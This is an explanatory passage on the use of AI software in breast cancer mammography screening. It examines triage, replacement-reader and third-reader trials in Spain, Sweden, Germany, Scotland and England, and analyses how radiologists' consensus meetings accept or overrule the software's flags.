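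The readers also had the software's support while reading and knew, or could work out, that they were seeing only the more suspicious examinations. According to the published figures, they recalled about 1,720 of the 11,384 women whose images they read, or 15%. The standard strategy recalled about 1,500 women in total, including some with low scores. If it recalled about 1% of the women with low scores, as the German readers did for examinations rated normal, it recalled about 11% of those with high scores. On that assumption, the AI strategy increased recalls among women with high scores by about a third. The trial cannot show how much of the increase came from the scores and marks and how much from the higher prevalence of cancer in the list.

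The increase came almost entirely from ordinary mammograms. Allegretto reports that their recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and cancer detection by 1.6 per 1,000, while both stayed about the same for tomosynthesis. Among the 17,333 women with ordinary mammograms, that means roughly 225 more recalls and 28 more cancers detected, or about eight extra recalls for each additional cancer. Tomosynthesis helps radiologists separate a real mass from overlapping tissue, so the software's marks may have helped less there. The number of readings fell by 62.1% for ordinary mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis.

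Of the 252 cancers, both strategies found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54 and the standard strategy alone found 24. Eleven of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed were in examinations scored 1 to 7, which radiologists would never have seen under that strategy. Radiologists read the other 13 examinations with AI support but did not recall the women.

ScreenPoint Medical, the software's manufacturer, compared the misses in a way that favoured its product. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) sets the 11 unread cancers against the 54 that radiologists missed without AI, but the like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54. The company also points out that only one of the two standard readers had flagged the cancer in ten of the 11 women (91%), which suggests that the signs were subtle. In other programmes where a consensus meeting reviews disagreements,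 the meeting might have dismissed some of those single flags, and the loss from not reading the examinations would then be smaller.

Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis examinations, about one for every 1,000 left unread, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary mammograms. The rate for mammograms is close to what single readers found in MASAI among women with the same scores. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a cut-off acceptable for mammograms may not suit tomosynthesis, where AI support also did not raise the number of cancers found.

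The design had two other limitations. It could not compare interval cancers, because every woman had the benefit of both strategies, and a cancer that both missed shows no difference between them. The programme had also used AI in its routine reading since March 2021. If the same radiologists read without it for the trial, they may have done worse because they had grown used to it. That could have made the AI strategy look better than it would against readers who had never used AI.

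When no radiologist reads an examination, the programme also loses checks unrelated to the software's accuracy. A radiologist notices when a breast is badly positioned or an image is blurred, and can ask for a repeat. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues as saying that programmes would need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before using such a workflow. Programmes would also need another way to deal with women who report a lump, whom the Córdoba trial excluded from the start.

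## AI in place of one of the two readers

When AI replaces one of the two readers, one radiologist still reads every mammogram, so she can catch a cancer that the software has missed. She doesn't see the software's output. Her worklist is unsorted and contains the same few cancers per thousand women as under ordinary double reading, so under the threshold rule she has no reason to flag more or less readily than before. However, the software's flags create work for the consensus meeting.

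### From a score to a consensus meeting

The software produces a score, and the programme has to decide in advance which scores count as a flag. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how they set the cut-off for ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial of a replacement reader. They ran the software, Insight MMG, on 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals, a set with more cancers than usual. They then chose the cut-off, 53.4, at which the software and one radiologist together would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same product with a cut-off of 40.

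In ScreenTrustCAD, one flag from any reader was enough to send an examination to a consensus meeting. For one radiologist and the software, this rule gives

examinations discussed = radiologist's flags + software's flags − examinations that both flagged

The total is smallest when the radiologist and the software flag the same women, and largest when they flag entirely different women. In Stockholm, the overlap was small. The software flagged 3,162 examinations, and neither of the two radiologists had flagged 1,898 of them. A lower cut-off would therefore have filled the meetings mostly with examinations that radiologists considered normal.

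A cut-off that suits one set of mammograms may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography software in the background at two London screening services, without affecting the women's care. The team had set the software's cut-offs using images from 2016. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of examinations at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Had the software's flags counted at the second service, between 12.3% and 17.6% of all examinations would have needed a joint review, depending on how many the software and the first readers both flagged. After the team raised the cut-offs, the software flagged 6.7% and 10%.

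The model of mammography machine can have a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues also examined stored mammograms, in which the software flagged 6.3% of examinations from an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those from a newer one. A programme that buys new machines could therefore have more examinations to discuss at its meetings, even if the women and the radiologists stay the same.

The extra work also depends on which flags a programme reviews. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with the same Google software on stored examinations from two London centres, and had 22 readers arbitrate. At the centre that reviews every flag, reviews rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. At the centre that reviews only disagreements, they rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, because the first reader disagreed with the software more than twice as often as with a colleague. One probable reason is that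 English second readers can often see the first reader's opinion and tend to follow it, as Cooper and colleagues found, whereas the software reads independently.

A programme that replaces one reader with AI still needs a second radiologist for examinations the software cannot handle. Warren and colleagues had to exclude 8.7% of examinations for this reason, including those of women with implants. Two people would still have to read these, so the saving in readings fell from 50% to 46%.

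### What the Stockholm trial found

Between April 2021 and June 2022, 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 took part in ScreenTrustCAD at Capio S:t Göran Hospital. Two radiologists and the software each assessed every examination, and neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the software's. The hospital's eleven breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, read the examinations.

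In this paired design, the researchers could compare four arrangements on the same women. For each arrangement, they counted only the flags from its readers, then followed the flagged examinations through the actual meeting, recall and biopsy. For one radiologist plus the software, they always used the first radiologist's reading.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
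|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 4,104 (7.4%) | 4,972 (8.9%) | 3,162 (5.7%) | 6,002 (10.8%) |
| Women recalled | 1,629 (2.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 861 (1.5%) | 1,716 (3.1%) |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| PPV of recall | 15.3% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 15.7% |

The software alone flagged 19 of the cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, so replacing her with the software meant detecting those 19 cancers and missing the eight. In all 19 cases, the software had marked the spot where the biopsy later confirmed the cancer.

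The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 examinations and the software alone flagged 1,898, so replacing the radiologist with the software sent 868 more examinations to a meeting, a rise of 21%. That is about 79 additional discussions for each additional cancer. Recalls still fell by 4%, because nearly all the flags from the software alone were dismissed at the meetings.

Before the trial, the team had decided to accept up to 15% fewer cancers detected when software replaced one of the two radiologists, or 213 instead of 250. They based this generous margin on an earlier Swedish comparison, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. In the trial, one radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9% more.

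That gain was larger than the 2% the team had aimed for when they set the cut-off. Dembrower and colleagues put it at 6% in one passage, but their counts give 4%. They take the difference from their target as a warning that a cut-off based on old mammograms may need regular adjustment, and note that no quality assurance protocols yet exist for detecting drift in the software's performance.

Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions in a population of 100,000 women. If a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, as Dembrower and colleagues suppose it might, the combined time for reading and discussion would fall by about 39%. If two radiologists each spend that long on every discussion, the saving would be about 31%.

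### The colleague who was still reading

In the trial, two radiologists read every examination, and each knew that a colleague and the software would read it too. The trial's figure for one radiologist and AI therefore combines the software's flags with the decisions of a radiologist working under ordinary double reading. The trial could not detect how radiologists might change their behaviour without a second radiologist. They might take more care, flag doubtful cases more readily so that others share the decision, or relax because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

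The radiologists at the meetings also had information they would lack in routine use. When only the software had flagged an examination, they knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. If the software had replaced one reader, only one colleague would have called the examination normal. Dembrower and colleagues think this knowledge made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the flag, and that the trial probably underestimates what the software can find.

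The trial can also overstate how many cancers one radiologist and the software would detect in routine use. Suppose the software and the second radiologist both flagged a cancer that the first radiologist had missed. The trial credits it to the combination of the first radiologist and the software, but the second radiologist's flag also supported recalling the woman when the meeting discussed her case. In routine use, only the software would have flagged the cancer, and the meeting might have dismissed the flag. The published totals don't show how many cancers this affects.

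Both problems are worse for the software on its own, which found almost as many cancers as two radiologists with 47% fewer recalls. The meetings that decided on those recalls knew what two radiologists had concluded about the same images. If no radiologist had read the mammograms beforehand, the meetings would have had less reason to dismiss the software's false alarms and might have recalled many more women.

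As in Córdoba, the design also prevents a comparison of interval cancers between the arrangements, because every woman benefited from all the readings. The team planned to follow the women for 23 months to estimate how many cancers all three readers missed or the meetings wrongly dismissed.

### After the second reader left

S:t Göran put the arrangement into routine use in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to reduce the waiting lists. Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, has presented the results at conferences, but no peer-reviewed account appears to exist yet. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* gives figures from her December 2024 talk.

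| | Radiologist as second reader | AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Examinations flagged | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found | 93 | 154 |
| Detection rate as reported | 4.8 per 1,000 | 5.5 per 1,000 |
| Detection rate from the counts | 5.7 per 1,000 | 5.8 per 1,000 |
| PPV of recall as reported | 15.3% | 22.5% |

The reported cancers give almost the same detection rate in both periods, so they do not support the reported rise in detection. The earlier PPV is also inconsistent, because 93 cancers and a recall rate of 2.8% would give about 20%, not the reported 15.3%, which is the same as the trial's result for two radiologists. The figures may come from different comparison periods. Nicholls reports another set from a talk in September 2025, with a 12.2% rise in detection and a 26% fall in recalls, compared with a fall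 of about 11% in the earlier talk.

Flags and recalls are the more useful results here because they bear on the question the trial left open. With the second radiologist gone, 8.7% of examinations went to a meeting, close to the 8.9% the trial had predicted. If the software flagged the same share of examinations as before, the remaining radiologists can't have started flagging much more or less often on their own. But a change in the software's share could hide a change in theirs, and the flag rate does not show whether they miss more cancers. Dembrower expected results on interval cancers by June 2025, but Nicholls's account of the September talk contains none.

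Overall reading time fell by 36%, which is between the trial's two estimates. Before the change, women waited five to six weeks, but the queue has since disappeared. Dembrower says her colleagues were sceptical at first, and that the consensus meetings have become more important.

### AI as an extra reader

Some programmes have kept both radiologists and added the software as a third reader, hoping to find more cancers. This saves no readings and creates extra reviews.

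*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports on the introduction of this arrangement in Hungary in three phases, from a pilot at one centre to full routine use. The arrangement found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. If both radiologists had called an examination normal but the software had flagged it, a single radiologist decided whether to recall the woman, instead of a consensus meeting. Some of the researchers were employed by Kheiron Medical Technologies, a manufacturer of mammography software.

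In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added Transpara to the double reading of examinations from 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. An examination that scored 10 went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In Scotland, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, also added AI to the screening of 10,889 women in the NHS Grampian region (the GEMINI study). Readers received the software's findings only when it suggested a recall and the ordinary process had decided against one. Together with the Stockholm figures for two radiologists and AI, these studies show what a third reader adds.

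| | Stockholm | German unit | Grampian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional reviews | 1,898 (3.4% of women) | 861 (5.6%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Additional recalls | 87 | 149 | 55 |
| Additional cancers | 19 | 10 | 11 |
| Rise in cancers found | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms per additional cancer | 3.6 | 13.9 | 4.0 |

The relative gains are similar, although the studies used three different products and the share of women needing an extra review varied almost fourfold. The increase in false alarms varied as much. In the German unit, recalls rose by 22% and the PPV of recall fell from 15.2% to 13.7%.

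Readers in Grampian finished 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds and dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 examinations. In more than half of the dismissed cases, the area looked the same as on the woman's earlier mammograms. Another 30% showed benign features, and 7% showed calcium in blood vessels. De Vries and colleagues estimate that the extra reviews added 6% to the reading workload. Arbitrators had already dismissed four of the eleven additional cancers before the software's finding prompted another look.

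The German study also suggests that replacing a reader with AI could change which cancers a programme finds. The software alone flagged nine invasive cancers, all of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type, so some of them may be overdiagnosed. It missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. Lehnen and colleagues caution that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

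The German study's figures are more encouraging about lobular cancer, which the MASAI researchers suspected might receive low AI scores. Transpara gave its highest score to 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged only seven. The study used the same algorithm as MASAI, according to the manufacturer. But the figures would not include any lobular cancer that the software and both radiologists missed.

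Lehnen and colleagues also modelled the results without one of the two radiologists, using the average of the unit's ten readers. Radiologists would have discussed 1,848 examinations at the meetings, 32% more than under double reading. They would have recalled 704 women instead of 689 and found 110 cancers instead of 105. The net gain in cancers found was thus proportionally similar to that in Stockholm, where adding the software found 19 more and removing the second radiologist lost eight. But recalls rose by 2% in the German model and fell by 4% in Stockholm. During the study, the German radiologists learned about the software's findings at the meetings, which may have influenced how they read later examinations.

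Adjusting the software's cut-off would still have left a trade-off between workload and detection. After the study, the team tried a different rule that added masses with a score of 9 and left out some low-scoring calcifications. The software would have detected 107 of the 115 cancers instead of 102, but it would have flagged 1,759 examinations instead of 1,223. Because the researchers chose the rule after seeing which cancers the software had missed, the rule would probably do less well on new examinations.

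### A replacement reader that can only confirm a normal result

The Grampian team also used the stored results to simulate ways of saving work. In one simulation, the software counted as the second reader only if it agreed with the first radiologist that an examination was normal. Otherwise, a second radiologist read the images as usual. The software's role here is narrower than in Stockholm, because its flag leads to a reading by another radiologist, who may see nothing suspicious, rather than directly to a meeting.

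At the cut-off the researchers preferred, this arrangement reduced the workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and found every cancer that routine double reading had found. Recalls fell because some women had been recalled only because a second radiologist suspected cancer, and that radiologist would no longer have read their images. Combining the arrangement with the live extra reviews found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls. The workload then fell by up to 31% with one arbitrator for the extra reviews, but by only 19% with three.

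These results assume that the first radiologist would read in the same way if no colleague followed her, but neither GEMINI nor ScreenTrustCAD tested this. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations could not capture such changes in behaviour. A fault in older computer code also kept the images of 4,992 women, more than a quarter of those who attended, from reaching the software. The software then rejected another 10% of examinations as outside its intended use.

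Kelly and colleagues met other obstacles in London. The national screening computer system could not record the software's results automatically, and it needed a reason for each recall, which the software did not supply. The NHS programme's rules also require two human readers. But the software's result was ready about 18 minutes after the woman's examination, while the first radiologist's reading took a median of two days.

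### The EDITH trial

Professional bodies and specialists have been cautious about replacing a reader with AI. *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, concludes that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, but that the best way to introduce it is unknown. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* quotes the oncologist Suzette Delaloge, who thinks the value of AI as a second reader has not yet been formally demonstrated and expects a British study to help settle the question.

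That study is EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which compares AI as a replacement reader with AI triage and with ordinary double reading. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers planned to enrol the first woman in May 2026. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. NHS England expects the other centres to follow over the coming months, according to its *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

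The trial randomly assigns each clinic day at a centre to one of three arrangements, so all women who attend that day have their mammograms read the same way.

- In the control group, two human readers assess each examination.
- In the replacement group, one human reader assesses the examination and the software is applied afterwards in place of the second reader.
- In the triage group, the software sorts the examinations first, and its result determines whether one or two people read them. The readers know the result, and examinations with a very high score always go to arbitration.

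In both AI groups, human arbitrators resolve disagreements between readers or between a reader and the software. Women can opt out, and two people will read any examination that the software cannot process. Each centre uses one randomly allocated product. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the researchers have tested four of the products for accuracy.

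Most examinations in EDITH's replacement group will have no second radiologist. A radiologist who reads a whole clinic day under one arrangement will probably know that she is reading alone, so any change in her behaviour should show up in the results. The paired trial in Stockholm could not detect such a change. The researchers intend to record how readers' performance varies with their experience, the number of examinations they read, the length of a batch and the software's cut-off, and to measure how often examinations go to arbitration.

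The trial would count an AI arrangement as better only if it found at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, about the gain in MASAI's first analysis, and caused at most two additional recalls per 1,000. In Stockholm, replacing one reader with AI found only 0.2 more cancers per 1,000, and a gain that small in Britain would miss the target even if recalls fell. British women are screened every three years and have more cancers to find, which leaves more room for improvement.

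The researchers will publish their main comparison of detection and recalls before they finish counting interval cancers. They plan to enrol women until November 2028 and to count interval cancers for three years after each screening, so the count will not be complete until late 2031.

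## How consensus meetings treat what AI finds

A flag from the software does not automatically lead to a recall. In Stockholm, in Grampian and in the London study of arbitration, radiologists looked at each flagged examination again, usually knowing whether the software or a colleague had flagged it, and could overrule the flag. A cancer that only the software has spotted therefore leads to a biopsy only if the radiologists find the suspicion convincing, often after one or two colleagues have called the same images normal.

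Although they cover different sets of women, two English studies of Google's software suggest that most of the potential gain in detection disappears at arbitration. Kelly and colleagues calculated what would happen if the software replaced the second reader, counting every flag as a detection and including cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. Detection would have risen by 18% to 20%, to 10.2 per 1,000 women, and arbitration readings by 60%. When Warren and colleagues had readers arbitrate such examinations at two London centres, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with the software and 7.6 without it.

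### Who had flagged the examination

In the Stockholm trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and AI software each assessed every examination independently. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted 5,489 flagged examinations by who had flagged them and followed each group through the consensus meeting. The last column of the table gives cancers as a share of all flagged examinations in each group, including those where the meeting did not recall the woman.

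| Who flagged | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22.1% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
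| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.3% | 28.3 |

A single radiologist's flag led to a recall three times as often as a flag from the software alone, although the software's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The mismatch between recalls and cancers was larger when two readers agreed. Consensus meetings recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists and 39% of those flagged by the software and one radiologist, but women in the second group were almost seven times as likely to be diagnosed with cancer.

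Only radiologists had flagged 623 of the recalled women, nearly half the total. These women had 18 of the 235 cancers. That is about 34 false alarms for each cancer, compared with 3.5 among women flagged only by the software. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, as in the earlier examples, recalling the women flagged only by radiologists did more harm than good.

The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the paper's abstract, which is too small a difference to affect the comparison. The analysis also leaves out 590 women who are in the trial's main report. By subtraction, these women account for 513 flags, about 363 recalls and 34 cancers, and a radiologist had flagged nearly all of their examinations. But the main report's totals show the same contrast, with cancer found in 2.7% of the women recalled without a flag from the software and 28.6% of those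 recalled with one.

Consensus meetings sometimes acted on the software's flag alone. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman, which the software scored 73 and neither radiologist had flagged. She had a 9-millimetre invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node. Another woman, aged 49, had a 6-millimetre tumour and a score of 54, just above the cut-off.

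### Distrust, good judgement or invisible signs

The simplest explanation for these figures is that radiologists trust each other more than they trust the software. Dembrower and colleagues describe a "differential reliance on decision support" that depends on whether a colleague or AI flagged the examination, and think it may hide some of the software's benefit. In a department of eleven breast radiologists, the reader who flagged an examination may also be at the meeting to argue for her suspicion, while the software provides only a mark and a score.

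A meeting that applied the same standard to every flag could still have produced similar figures. Suppose it recalls any woman whose chance of cancer it puts at 3% or more. Suppose also that among 100 women flagged by the software alone, five have a 25% chance of cancer and the others almost none, while among 100 flagged by one radiologist alone, 15 have a 3.5% chance and the others almost none. The meeting would recall 5% of the first group, with a PPV of 25%, and 15% of the second, with a PPV of 3.5%. These are close to the Stockholm figures. If the software's flags are mostly obvious false alarms with a few convincing cancers among them, good judgement would produce a low recall rate and a high PPV.

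The reasons Scottish reviewers gave for their decisions fit this explanation. De Vries and colleagues reported that most of the areas reviewers in Grampian dismissed looked benign or hadn't changed since the last mammogram. Others were scars from earlier surgery (2.6%) or areas an assessment clinic had already cleared (1.6%). Reviewers recalled 0.8% of women when the review took up to 30 seconds and 17% when it took one to two minutes, so they seem to have spent more time on the doubtful cases. But three of the eleven extra cancers were found in the fastest reviews.

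The PPV also leaves out every cancer among the women whom the meeting did not recall, because nobody biopsied them. The last column of the table leaves out these cancers too, and the omission is greatest for the software, since the meetings dismissed 95% of the flags that it alone had raised. If some of those flags were correct, dismissing them made the software's flags look less accurate than they were.

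The software may also respond to something in the image that radiologists can't see, even when they know where to look. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too, and a Norwegian review of past screening mammograms, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, gives an idea of how often it happens. Knowing where the cancer had appeared, the reviewers examined the screening images of 120 women who later had interval cancers and whose examinations the software had given its highest score.

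| What the reviewers found | Women |
|---|---|
| Mark in the right place, cancer that the screening readers should have caught | 13 |
| Mark in the right place, slight but significant sign | 12 |
| Mark in the right place, slight and non-specific sign | 31 |
| Mark in the right place, nothing visible | 37 |
| Mark in the wrong place | 27 |

So even a meeting that took every mark seriously would probably have seen a good reason to recall only about 25 of the 120 women. To recall the 68 with a correct mark and a non-specific sign or none, it would have had to rely on the software's mark. The review also found a possible clue for meetings. The marks matched the cancer in both views of the breast in 48% of the cases with a significant sign or an overlooked cancer, but in only 21% of the others.

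In most of the dismissals in Grampian, reviewers saw what the software had marked and judged it harmless. They gave "no lesions seen" as the reason for only 2.4% of dismissals. Signs that reviewers can't see may explain a much larger share of the dismissals that turn out to be mistakes.

### What follow-up could settle

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what happened to the women the meetings did not recall. The Stockholm meetings dismissed 1,800 examinations that only the software had flagged and 1,595 that only one radiologist had flagged. If cancers later appear much more often in the first group, at the spots the software had marked, the meetings gave its flags too little weight. If both groups have equally few cancers, the meetings were filtering sensibly. Radiologists who did not know the outcome would also have to look again at the cancers in the first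 group, to see whether the meeting could have recognised them.

The meetings' own decisions provide a rough standard. They recalled women whom both radiologists had flagged, although only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. By that standard, the 1,800 women whom the software flagged but the meetings dismissed should have been recalled if at least 45 of them had cancer. About 97 women in the Stockholm analysis would have an interval cancer within two years at the rate seen under ordinary double reading in MASAI. Google's software flagged 27% of the interval cancers in the London study, and a similar share in Stockholm would be about 26, fewer than the 45 needed. This estimate mixes countries and products, and it leaves out cancers found at the next screening round. A smaller group of dismissed women with high scores could have merited recall even if the whole group did not.

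The researchers in Stockholm, Grampian and Germany had not finished such a follow-up when they published. The London researchers used old mammograms, so they already had the follow-up results. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial on the Stockholm analysis in which Lars Grimm of Duke University wrote that longer follow-up would show more fully how radiologists and AI influence the meeting.

### The cancers that London arbitrators overruled

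In the study by Warren and colleagues, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 examinations in pairs, outside working hours. Some examinations came with the opinions of two human readers, and others with those of one human reader and Google's software. The readers reviewed the current mammograms and any earlier ones before they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes, shown without scores, that the software had drawn around suspicious areas. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, but all had watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 training cases that showed the software's decision and the correct answer.

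The software had recommended recall for 3,124 women without cancer whose examinations went to arbitration, and the readers overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the 39 months of follow-up. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found the other 52.

By this count, the readers avoided 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed, slightly more than the 20 that would balance one missed cancer in the earlier examples. But in 36 of the 84 cases for which the researchers knew the cancer's position, the software had marked the wrong place, so a recall might have led the clinic to examine healthy tissue. In the other 48, it had marked only the cancer (24 cases), the cancer and other areas (20), or one of a woman's two or more cancers (four). If only these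 48 cases count as correct warnings, the readers avoided about 48 false alarms for each correct warning they dismissed.

Cancer appeared after the original screening in about 3.3% of the women whose AI flags the readers overruled, compared with 0.8% of all the women in whom that screening had found nothing. But the readers were also sceptical of human flags on such early cancers.

| Cancers that appeared after the original screening | Two human readers | One human reader and software |
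|---|---|---|
| Flagged before arbitration | 51 | 124 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 21 (41%) | 31 (25%) |

These counts follow from the published percentages. Arbitration dismissed most of the early cancers in both groups, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. One centre reviews only disagreements, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Two people agree more often than a person and the software do, so fewer human flags went to arbitration there.

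The readers said they were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 48% of all the arbitrated examinations it had read. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93, compared with 51%, and the readers reported that these had changed their decision in two-thirds of the cases where they had them. The software doesn't use earlier images. A suspicious area that looked the same three years ago is usually harmless, but some of these areas may have been slow-growing cancers. The software also drew an average of 1.27 wrong boxes per examination on the overruled cancers, compared with 0.52 on the examinations of women with cancer generally, which may have distracted the readers or made the software look unreliable.

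After the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it marked too many calcifications, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images were available. Both complaints concern real weaknesses, so the readers' distrust of this product was at least partly justified.

Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, give Google's account of the 93 cancers and call for more research on building experts' trust and explaining the software's results. But greater trust would not have helped the readers recognise the cancer in the 36 cases where the software had marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues suggest more specific changes, such as showing the type of finding and the software's confidence in each mark, including earlier images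 in its analysis, and telling readers which of its predictions turned out to be right. They also mention sending the examinations the software is most confident about straight to recall, so that no one could overrule it.

Another British group was less hopeful and concluded that a commercial algorithm was "not currently of sufficient accuracy" for the NHS programme, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*. The group worked at one of 14 sites that ran the algorithm silently alongside double reading, and recorded the examinations that only the software had flagged among nearly 10,000 mammograms.

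### When the second reader doesn't know who read first

Radiologists in Stockholm and London always knew which flags came from the software, so nobody could compare their decisions with and without that knowledge. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Strasbourg in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, but with a second reader instead of a consensus meeting.

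One study used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial system, Hera-MI's Breast-SlimView, each did a first read and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all 220 examinations once and could accept, remove or add boxes. Whether they saw a first read from the software or from a radiologist was random, as was whether they were told which. All boxes looked the same.

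The researchers set the software's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, but its specificity was lower (71.5% against 84.5%). After the second read, 80.8% of decisions were correct when the software had read first, and 85.0% when a radiologist had. Sensitivity (85.2% against 90.7%) and specificity (79.5% against 83.6%) were both lower with the software first.

Sossavi and colleagues separate two effects behind this result. The total effect is the whole change in final decisions when the software takes over the first read, including the harm from its additional false alarms. The odds of a correct final decision were a quarter lower when the software read first (odds ratio 0.75, uncertainty range 0.58 to 0.97).

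The controlled direct effect measures only how the second reader responds. It compares her decisions after first reads by the software and by a colleague that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct decision were about twice as high when the software made the first read (odds ratio 2.14, uncertainty range 1.45 to 3.15). At this ratio, for example, a second reader who corrected half of a colleague's mistakes would correct about 68% of the software's. The two effects point in opposite directions because the software made many more mistakes, and second readers did not correct enough of them to make up the difference.

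This doesn't prove that the radiologists examined the software's findings more critically, because its mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The benefit came mainly from correcting false alarms. Second readers removed 63% of the software's wrong boxes around large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those around benign masses. The researchers assigned the first reader at random, but they couldn't ensure that the software and the radiologists made the same kinds of mistake.

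When second readers knew who had read first, they corrected a mistake in 19.1% of the readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not. These figures are consistent with 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The abstract attributes the rise to knowing that the first reader was AI, but the figures combine first reads by the software and by radiologists, so they show only that knowing the first reader's identity helped. The second readers had also received a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes, so knowing that it had drawn a box was useful.

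Second readers also removed 13 boxes that correctly marked a cancer, all of them drawn by the software. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. The second reader knew that the software had drawn the box in seven cases and did not know in the other six. If second readers had removed these boxes mainly because they distrusted the software, they should have removed far fewer when they did not know the source. The numbers are small, and readers may have recognised the software's boxes in other ways, but the near-even split suggests that they rejected these cancers because of what they saw in the image.

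The experiment is less informative about the size of these effects in a real programme. Because 39% of the women had cancer, readers were probably more alert than usual, and they had no earlier mammograms to consult. Even after adjustment to a normal share of cancers, the estimated recall rates were 20.8% with the software first and 16.8% with a radiologist first, several times the usual European rate. One of the researchers, Mickaël Tardy, works for Hera-MI, although the main result was unfavourable to the company's product.

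### Why radiologists doubt the software in one place and follow it in another

In experiments by Dratsch and by the Nottingham group, readers followed wrong suggestions far too often, which seems to contradict this scepticism. But the Nottingham readers were sceptical too, and rejected many of the software's false alarms, as the Stockholm meetings did. The cancers they missed were those the software had not marked correctly.

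A radiologist can inspect a spot the software has marked and decide that it is harmless, but when there are no marks she has nothing to check, and their absence may reassure her about the whole breast.

The experiments also differed from the Stockholm meetings in that radiologists saw the software's opinion while still forming their own. By the time of a Stockholm meeting, two radiologists had already given their opinions, and a recall on the software's flag alone meant disagreeing with both. The software's suggestions were right 70% of the time in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, while 99 of every 100 flags that only the software raised in Stockholm led to no cancer diagnosis. Radiologists who see results like Stockholm's every week have good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

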